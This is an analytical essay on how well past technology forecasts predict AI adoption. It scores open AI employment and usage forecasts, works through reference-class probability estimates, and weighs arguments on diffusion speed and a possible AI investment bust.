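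Firms report that AI has had almost no effect on jobs so far. The Census Bureau asked them in the winter of 2023–24 how AI had changed their total employment over six months, and asked again two years later. Tabarrok reports that 2.6 percent of firms in the first survey and 2.0 percent in the second said it had fallen. Slightly more said it had risen each time. The surveys would not detect a firm that hired fewer people than it otherwise would have.

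Most panel forecasters, like Todd, expected that AI would not yet have large effects on growth or employment, and it has not. The 421 forecasters in the 2025 survey made one overestimate, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6 percent did. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports a similar split in older forecasts, which were too low on benchmarks and slightly too high on economic indicators, although the second error was small enough to be chance.

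### Forecasts that are still open

Many forecasts cover dates between now and 2030, and those below include a number that someone could in principle check. Two of Gartner's forecasts come from Intelligibberish and *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a paper on measuring AI use in companies. The panel's work-hour figures come from *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a question on a small play-money prediction market.

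| Forecast | Due | Who made it, and their interest | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of business applications include AI agents for specific tasks | End of 2026 | Gartner, which sells advice to technology buyers | Under 5% in 2025 |
| 8% of US work hours involve generative AI | 2027 | LEAP's experts, some of whom work in the industry | 5.7% in 2025 |
| Companies cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects | End of 2027 | Gartner | No public count |
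| 33% of business software includes agents, which make 15% of daily work decisions | 2028 | Gartner | Under 1% and zero in 2024 |
| 1.3 billion AI agents in use | 2028 | IDC, a research firm, in work sponsored by Microsoft, which sells agents | No agreed definition |
| AI and automation replace about 7,800 back-office jobs at IBM | 2028 | IBM's chief executive, who sells AI to businesses | Only IBM can count them |
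| Firms raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% because of AI | About 2029 | The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues, who buy AI | Nine in ten report no effect so far |
| 18% of US work hours involve generative AI | 2030 | LEAP's experts | 5.7% in 2025 |
| AI replaces 9 million jobs worldwide and creates 11 million | 2030 | World Economic Forum, from a survey of large employers | No public count |
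| AI could remove half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% | By 2030 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which sells AI models | No clear sign in firms' reports |

The forecasts of job losses are much further apart than they look. If the 0.7 percent cut that executives forecast applied to all private employment in the United States, about a million jobs would be lost over three years. Unemployment of 10 percent would mean roughly ten million more people out of work than today. Amodei's warning also shows that it can be hard to tell how a forecaster's commercial interest affects a forecast. Claiming that AI will replace office workers advertises a product that can do office work, but it also invites regulation.

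Gartner's forecasts for agents do not fit together well. In June 2025 it expected a third of business software to include agents by 2028. About two months later it expected 40 percent of business applications to include them by the end of 2026. The two definitions differ slightly, but a supplier can meet either by adding a small assistant to an existing program, whether or not any customer uses it. Both are therefore forecasts of what companies will sell. The forecast about cancelled projects is closer to a forecast of adoption, but nobody keeps a register of agent projects, so Gartner will probably have to judge its accuracy from its own surveys.

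Gartner has underestimated failure rates before. In July 2024 it predicted that companies would abandon at least 30 percent of generative AI projects after the trial stage by the end of 2025. The average organisation in S&P's 2025 survey dropped 46 percent of its AI trials.

The forecast of AI's share of work hours is the easiest to check because a public survey already measures it. The experts' forecast of 8 percent for 2027 looks cautious beside the 5.7 percent measured in 2025, and Todd has forecast 12 percent. Traders on the play-money market thought 5 to 10 percent was most likely. They gave a 14 percent chance to a figure below 5 percent, which would mean that use had fallen since 2025 or that the survey had changed its question.

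## Applying the record to a present AI forecast

The five technologies best known for missing their forecasts had different problems, and in most cases something identifiable later removed the problem at least partly.

| Case | Kind of miss | Main cause | What later removed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation | Late, and still a small share of text | Time spent finding and fixing errors | Better recognition, by about 2016, though most people still preferred to type |
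| Machine translation | Late, and first used for rough reading instead of publishing | Output too poor to compete with cheap human translators | Free web services for people who would never have hired a translator, then better models |
| Expert systems | Much smaller than forecast, then absorbed into other software | Poor fit with the job and the cost of upkeep | Partly removed by models that learn from text, so nobody has to write the rules |
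| Self-driving cars | Late, and far fewer than forecast | Rare errors with severe costs | Partly removed by hundreds of millions of miles of driving and gradual release |
| Picturephone | Never caught on, though video calls did decades later | High price and too few people to call | Free software on phones and computers that people already owned |

Better technology was seldom enough for wide adoption. Web translation and video calls spread once they were free and ran on equipment people had bought for other reasons. Chatbots met both conditions from the start, so the Picturephone's price is a poor guide to their adoption. The other causes of slow adoption still matter, but how much depends on the job.

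### Four present uses

| Use | Checking cost | Error cost | Workflow fit | User preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Low where tests exist, high for open-ended design | Medium | Good | Strongly for AI |
| Customer service | High before a reply goes out | Usually low | Fair | Mixed |
| Medical documentation | Medium | Medium to high | Good | Doctors mostly for AI |
| Legal work | Low for citations, high for omissions | High | Good for drafting, poor for advice sold directly to the public | Mixed |

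These ratings are judgments.

**Programming** has the best ratings. Code, tests and instructions are already text on a computer, and a programmer can usually undo a bad change before customers see it. Many programmers now refuse to work without AI, even for a study. Calhoon, a newsletter writer, describes research at UC San Diego in which a veteran developer said of writing code by hand, "That ship has sailed and good riddance." The experts in that research still planned the work and supervised the agents closely.

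AI's work is hardest to check when nobody can write a test for success. A computer can check a mathematical proof or a bug fix, but it cannot yet check whether a research question was worth asking. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. When they asked agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

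**Customer service** replies are hard to check because the customer reads them as soon as the AI writes them. Having an employee approve every message would eliminate most of the saving. Most errors cost the company little, but it is responsible for them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after its chatbot gave wrong information about refunds on bereavement fares. Adoption is easier because customers already type their questions, but an AI system is of limited use until the company lets it change orders and issue refunds. Customer preference is the biggest obstacle, since people want to be able to reach a person, as Klarna found.

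Medical documentation is easier to check than a diagnosis because the doctor who reads the draft was in the room. Errors can still be serious, for example if the draft omits an allergy and nobody corrects it. AI scribes fit the work well because they listen to a conversation that would happen anyway, and doctors like them even when they save little time.

Adoption figures for doctors need careful reading for the same reason. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the American Medical Association's survey counts transcribing dictated notes as use of AI. About 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. Someone who saw only the total for AI use could easily think doctors were handing diagnosis over to AI.

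A lawyer can easily look up every case cited in an AI-written draft, but noticing an argument that the draft left out is much harder. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that better AI will not by default get clients the results they want for less money. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026) summarizes their three reasons as regulatory barriers, adversarial dynamics and the errors of human oversight.

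The regulatory barriers include rules against practicing law without a license, which may stop people from getting legal help directly from AI. Adversarial dynamics arise because a lawsuit has two sides. If AI halves the cost of writing a motion and both sides file twice as many, each side spends as much on writing as before, has twice as many motions to answer, and is no more likely to win. In this example, lawyers have adopted AI heavily, but their clients have gained nothing. A firm that bills by the hour also has a reason not to work faster.

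The ratings match how companies use AI. Random Chaos, summarizing a 2026 presentation by the technology analyst Benedict Evans, reports that business adoption is concentrated in code, support and document work. But this is weak confirmation, because anyone rating these uses in late 2026 already knows which ones were widely adopted.

### One forecast, step by step

Experts on the LEAP panel forecast that generative AI will be involved in 18 percent of American work hours in 2030, up from 5.7 percent in 2025. This is a forecast of intensity of use. The past record can be applied to it in five steps.

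1. State exactly what would count as success. Here it is a share of at least 18 percent in 2030. If the experts' figure is the middle of the range they thought possible, they gave this about even odds.
2. Choose a reference class and take its base rate. In Albright's scoring of forecasts made in 1967, about 45 percent came true.
3. Turn the base rate into odds by dividing the chance of success by the chance of failure. That gives 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or 0.82.
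4. Multiply the odds by a factor for the technology's features. The factor is how common those features were among forecasts that came true, divided by how common they were among forecasts that failed. If 60 percent of the successes had cheap checking and good workflow fit, and 30 percent of the failures did, the factor would be 2 and the new odds would be 1.64.
5. Turn the odds back into a probability by dividing them by one plus themselves. That gives 1.64 ÷ 2.64, or 62 percent.

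A factor of one half would suit a technology whose features were twice as common among the failures. The same steps with three different reference classes give these results:

| Reference class | Base rate | With a factor of ½ | With a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funk: magazine "breakthroughs" that reached $10 billion in sales | 12% | 6% | 21% |
| Albright: innovations forecast in 1967 that arrived by 2000 | 45% | 29% | 62% |
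| Kott and Perconti: military technologies that existed by 2020 | 76% | 61% | 86% |

Both factors are assumptions. Nobody has counted how many successes and failures in the old collections involved easy checking or a good fit with the job. One reason to keep the factors close to 1 is that ratings of products' features did not improve predictions when Vartanova and colleagues tried to forecast changes in product ownership.

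The choice of reference class makes the most difference. Switching from Funk's class to Kott and Perconti's multiplies the odds by 23, while going from a factor of one half to a factor of 2 multiplies them by four. Weeks spent studying how well AI suits accountants could therefore change the answer less than choosing a different set of past predictions.

Two of these lists are poor comparisons for the LEAP forecast. Many of Funk's technologies were still research fields when the magazine picked them, whereas AI companies' sales are already far above $10 billion. Kott and Perconti asked whether a working system existed, but generative AI already exists, and the open question is whether its use at work will triple in five years. The closest match is probably the growth forecasts that the business press published in the 1960s and 1970s. Roughly half of those succeeded, which is near Albright's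 45 percent.

The factor should probably be near 1 as well. Programming has favorable features, but computer workers, customer service agents, lawyers, their assistants and doctors together hold only about one in fifteen American jobs. Even if they used AI in every working hour, that would be only about 7 percent of all work hours. To reach 18 percent, AI also has to spread through ordinary office work, sales, teaching and management, where tasks are less uniform and tests of success are rare. Fortune (2025) describes common problems there: companies add AI to old workflows, leave accountability unclear, and expect users to judge the output and manage the errors.

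So the estimate is 45 or 50 percent, about what the experts' own forecast implies. The historical record gives little reason to raise or lower it.

Other open forecasts are less likely to come true. Gartner expects AI agents to make 15 percent of daily work decisions by 2028, up from zero in 2024. Gartner had no existing use to extrapolate from, so its forecast more closely resembles the magazine's picks. By the same arithmetic, it has a 12 to 21 percent chance of coming true if its features are neutral or favorable.

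Recent forecasts of AI use form a newer reference class. Actual use exceeded the LEAP experts' forecast for 2025 and probably exceeded Deloitte's forecast for agent pilots, while OpenAI missed its target for users. Two successes out of three is 67 percent. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a common correction for tiny samples, lowers this to 60 percent. The estimate is weak because the sample is so small, but the cases at least involve the right technology. Preferring them to the 1967 list assumes that AI differs from past technologies, which is the point in dispute.

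### The case for using the old record

Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the view that AI will spread slowly. In their original essay, they expected its large economic effects to take decades because people and organizations change slowly, not because of any limit to what AI will be able to do. In their newsletter, they say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view.

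Their main reply to people who see AI spreading at record speed is that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of users a new capability overnight, but most of them may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. They conclude that instant access has probably made diffusion only slightly faster. They suggest it feels much faster because people now have to decide about each new tool as soon as they hear of it, whereas they could put off deciding about computers when computers were expensive.

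Vinsel (2026), a scholar of technology, reaches a similar view in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*. He argues that hype makes people experiment, a few early users show what is possible, and others then try the technology and keep what works for them. He finds adoption of generative AI so far "totally normal" and even boring. He gives no figures, so his account supports this pattern of adoption more than its speed. He also notes that when managers make their staff use a tool, the managers are the adopters, which matters for any survey that counts workers.

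### Electric motors in factories

The favorite historical parallel comes from the economist Paul David's *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in 1881, but around 1900 only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories, according to the economics newsletter Faster, Please!, which cites his article. Motors reached half of factory power in about 1920, and manufacturing productivity did not benefit much until then.

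Factories had to change before electric motors could bring large gains. According to History News Network, a steam-powered factory ran from one huge engine, with the machines stacked on several floors around it and driven by belts that all turned at the same speed. Replacing the engine with one large motor saved some fuel but left everything else as it was. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and could lay out the building to suit the work. Owners whose steam plants still ran well had little reason to make this change quickly.

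If a contract takes 4 hours to draft and 36 to approve, using AI to speed up the drafting is like swapping a factory's engine, because the approval still takes 36 hours. If motors went from 5 to 50 percent of factory power in 21 years and eventually supplied nearly all of it, their logistic growth rate was about 0.14 a year. At that rate, AI would go from 5.7 percent of work hours in 2025 to about 11 percent in 2030, and would not reach 18 percent until 2034. The LEAP forecast of 18 percent in 2030 needs a rate of about 0.26, nearly twice as fast.

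This calculation assumes that AI, like the motor, could eventually reach nearly every hour of work. It also assumes an S-curve, which may be wrong for this kind of measure. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, finds that technologies do not follow a logistic curve when measured by how heavily people use them. Under these assumptions, the experts' forecast implies that offices will reorganize around AI about twice as fast as factories did around motors.

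That is plausible, because a factory owner had to buy machinery and often put up a new building, while an office mostly has to change its procedures and software. Those changes are cheaper, but the people who have to agree to them may resist just as hard.

### Whether adoption lags have shortened

If technologies in general now spread much faster than they used to, forecasts based on the old record will be too pessimistic. Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies.

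Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extend this work to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, and find an average lag of 41 years. The lag is about 1.1 percent shorter for each later year of invention, which compounds to a reduction of about two thirds over a century.

| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag, years |
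|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The trend toward shorter adoption lags is real, but the evidence for it is weakest for recent technologies, which matter most for AI. Since 1990 the lag appears to have shrunk by 5.7 percent a year, five or six times as fast as before, but this estimate comes from only three technologies. All three are generations of mobile network, and each could use some of the previous one's masts and customers. The data also count everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it, so they measure what Narayanan and Kapoor call deployment. And a technology invented in 2009 can't show a lag of more than 14 years in data that end in 2023, so recent lags look short whatever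 happens later.

The lags in the table also depend on the start date chosen for each technology. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype in 1973, although electric cars were on sale in the 1890s. Counting from then would more than triple the lag.

Solar power and electric cars are recent technologies, but they spread slowly because people had to buy expensive equipment and infrastructure had to expand. Chatbots resemble the internet in this respect, and robotaxis resemble electric cars, so a forecaster should not assume that both will spread at the same speed.

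A lag also measures only when a country starts to use a technology. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies but falling further behind in depth of use, meaning how widely they used them. Fink and colleagues find the same for inventions before 1990. This favors Narayanan and Kapoor, since the unresolved forecasts about work are mostly about depth of use.

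### The case against

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues the opposite, that AI has spread faster than most technologies in history. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, while Instagram and Netflix took years. Narayanan and Kapoor call this comparison misleading because Instagram was of little use until a person's friends had joined, and Netflix launched as a subscription with a limited catalog. They add that ChatGPT took about another year to go from 100 million to 200 million users, so its growth slowed sharply once curious people had tried it.

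The slowdown didn't last. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, four times as many as when they saw the curve bend. They were right that two months of data prove very little, but they drew the wrong conclusion from a year of data. "Slightly faster" is also hard to reconcile with generative AI adoption, which was far ahead of personal computer and internet adoption at the same age, although the lead is much smaller at work.

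AI also improves while people are still deciding whether to use it. Early hybrid corn got better too, but over decades and one region at a time. METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down was out of date within months. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that use of "thinking" models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to think. A supplier removed a barrier for hundreds of millions of people with one update, which no one could do for steam-powered factories.

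That update removed a small barrier, though. The user did not have to learn anything or ask permission. A better model does not remove barriers such as a hospital's insurance policy or a company's approval procedure. The Mayo Clinic has more than 250 AI models, according to Prospect, and still employs far more radiologists than in 2016. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that diffusion is slow in safety-critical fields.

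The most serious objection to applying this record to AI is that AI may integrate itself into organizations. Electric motors could not redesign a factory, but AI agents can already write the code that connects two databases. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that there is no reason why AI could not do anything a person can, including managing other AIs. If AI falls short at some task, companies can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings. If this is right, expert systems are a poor guide to AI adoption, because a shortage of human specialists held them back.

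So far the evidence is mixed. Calhoon reports that four engineers at Anthropic built a product called Claude Cowork in ten days, with AI writing 90 percent of the code. This shows that AI has greatly shortened the step from a model to a product. The next step, from product to regular use inside a customer's business, still takes people. In 2025 OpenAI was sending its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and farmers directly, put its models to use. If its agents could have done this work, OpenAI would presumably have used them instead. This is the evidence most likely to change, however, because AI can improve a lot in a year.

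In an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), Narayanan expects AI to take over every task that somebody can specify precisely. He expects people to keep the tasks that can't be specified clearly, including working out what to do next, because nobody can foresee what might go wrong with them. Reorganizing a department is mostly that kind of task. His argument is about what people will choose to delegate, but competition may push them to delegate more than they would like.

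Citadel Securities, a financial firm quoted in Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), argues that even if AI systems improve themselves, companies will not necessarily adopt them at an accelerating rate. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, though they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defends the framework "unless and until" there is some such break with the past.

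They also think that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about everything at once. That suggests a way to handle the disagreement in a forecast, which is to weigh the two cases separately. Suppose someone gives a one-in-five chance that agents will do most of their own integration before 2030, and thinks the 18 percent forecast would then be 90 percent likely to come true. If the old record applies in the other four cases out of five, the overall chance is

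0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 45% = 54%

Someone who put the chance of such a break at 50 percent would get about 68 percent. The two camps therefore differ less on this forecast than one would expect from their arguments. A forecast that half of entry-level office jobs will disappear is very unlikely to come true without such a break, so its probability would depend almost entirely on the chance assigned to the break.

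The record of recent forecasts does not settle whether AI's effects will arrive slowly or quickly. Forecasts have been far too low on AI's abilities, a little low on its use and often too high on its effects on work. Narayanan and Kapoor's framework predicts roughly this pattern, with abilities moving fastest and effects on jobs slowest. But the same pattern would appear in the early years of a much faster change, because abilities have to come first in either case.

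### A model of boom and bust

All these estimates assume that money keeps flowing into AI. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, built a mathematical model in which it may not. For each technology it tracks four quantities:

- Supply grows with investment and wears out over time.
- Unmet demand grows toward the size of the market and shrinks as supply satisfies it.
- Investment grows when supply meets demand, because sales attract money, and otherwise fades.
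- The size of the market grows when demand for related technologies is higher than demand for this one. It never shrinks.

In symbols, with x for supply, y for demand, z for investment and u for market size, the rates of change are

- supply: b·z − d·x
- demand: r·y·(1 − y/u) − α·x·y
- investment: α·x·y − c·z
- market size: σ × (demand for related technologies − y), or zero if that is negative

The two numbers that matter most are α, which sets how strongly sales attract investment, and σ, which sets how strongly growth in one technology enlarges the market for neighboring technologies. Roman and Bertolotti call σ the diffusion rate, but it describes spillovers between technologies, not how many people adopt them.

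For a single technology with a fixed market, the result depends on α. Below 0.001, the product dies because sales don't attract enough money to maintain supply. Between 0.001 and about 0.005, it settles at a steady level. Above that, demand and investment rise and fall in a regular cycle. Investment takes time to become supply, so money keeps arriving after demand has been met, and the product is oversupplied until investors pull back.

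The full model links each of ten technologies to five others. With α and σ both at 0.001, the market overshoots once and settles down. Raising only σ to 0.005 makes the market swing irregularly between boom and bust, and the booms generally get bigger until demand collapses to zero. Two runs that start almost identically soon look quite different, so even if the model were correct, nobody could use it to forecast the date of a crash.

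The model makes strong assumptions, including that all ten technologies are identical. Roman and Bertolotti chose the numbers to illustrate possible behaviors, not to fit any market, and the time steps do not correspond to months or years. They compare the results with sales data for NFTs, digital certificates of ownership that people traded in a speculative craze, and the curves look alike. But NFTs had few practical uses, so they are a doubtful stand-in for software that half of American adults use every week. Roman and Bertolotti say that a new AI winter is possible but not inevitable, which is about as much as the model can support.

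The paper's advice is also hard to reconcile with its results. Roman and Bertolotti recommend more sharing of knowledge between technologies because it prolongs growth in a simpler version of the model without investors. In the full version, stronger spillovers are one of the two causes of the busts. They answer that open standards would also spread connections more evenly, and that networks without dominant hubs can tolerate stronger spillovers before becoming unstable. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

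They see the expert systems boom as an earlier example of heavy investment followed by disappointment. Funding and many of the companies did collapse, but sales grew over the decade. Demand did not fall to zero, whereas in the model it eventually does.

The dot-com crash suggests the same distinction. Technology stocks began to collapse in March 2000, but the share of American households with internet access rose from 41.5 percent that August to 50.5 percent in September 2001. Investors' loss of faith in companies gave households no reason to cancel a service they found useful.

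An AI crash could reduce use more than that one did, because many people use AI for free or at prices subsidized by investors. If suppliers had to raise prices, casual users might keep asking a few questions a day while heavy users, who account for most of the spending, cut back. A forecast of how many people use AI would then still be accurate, but a forecast of the share of work hours spent using it could be far too high.
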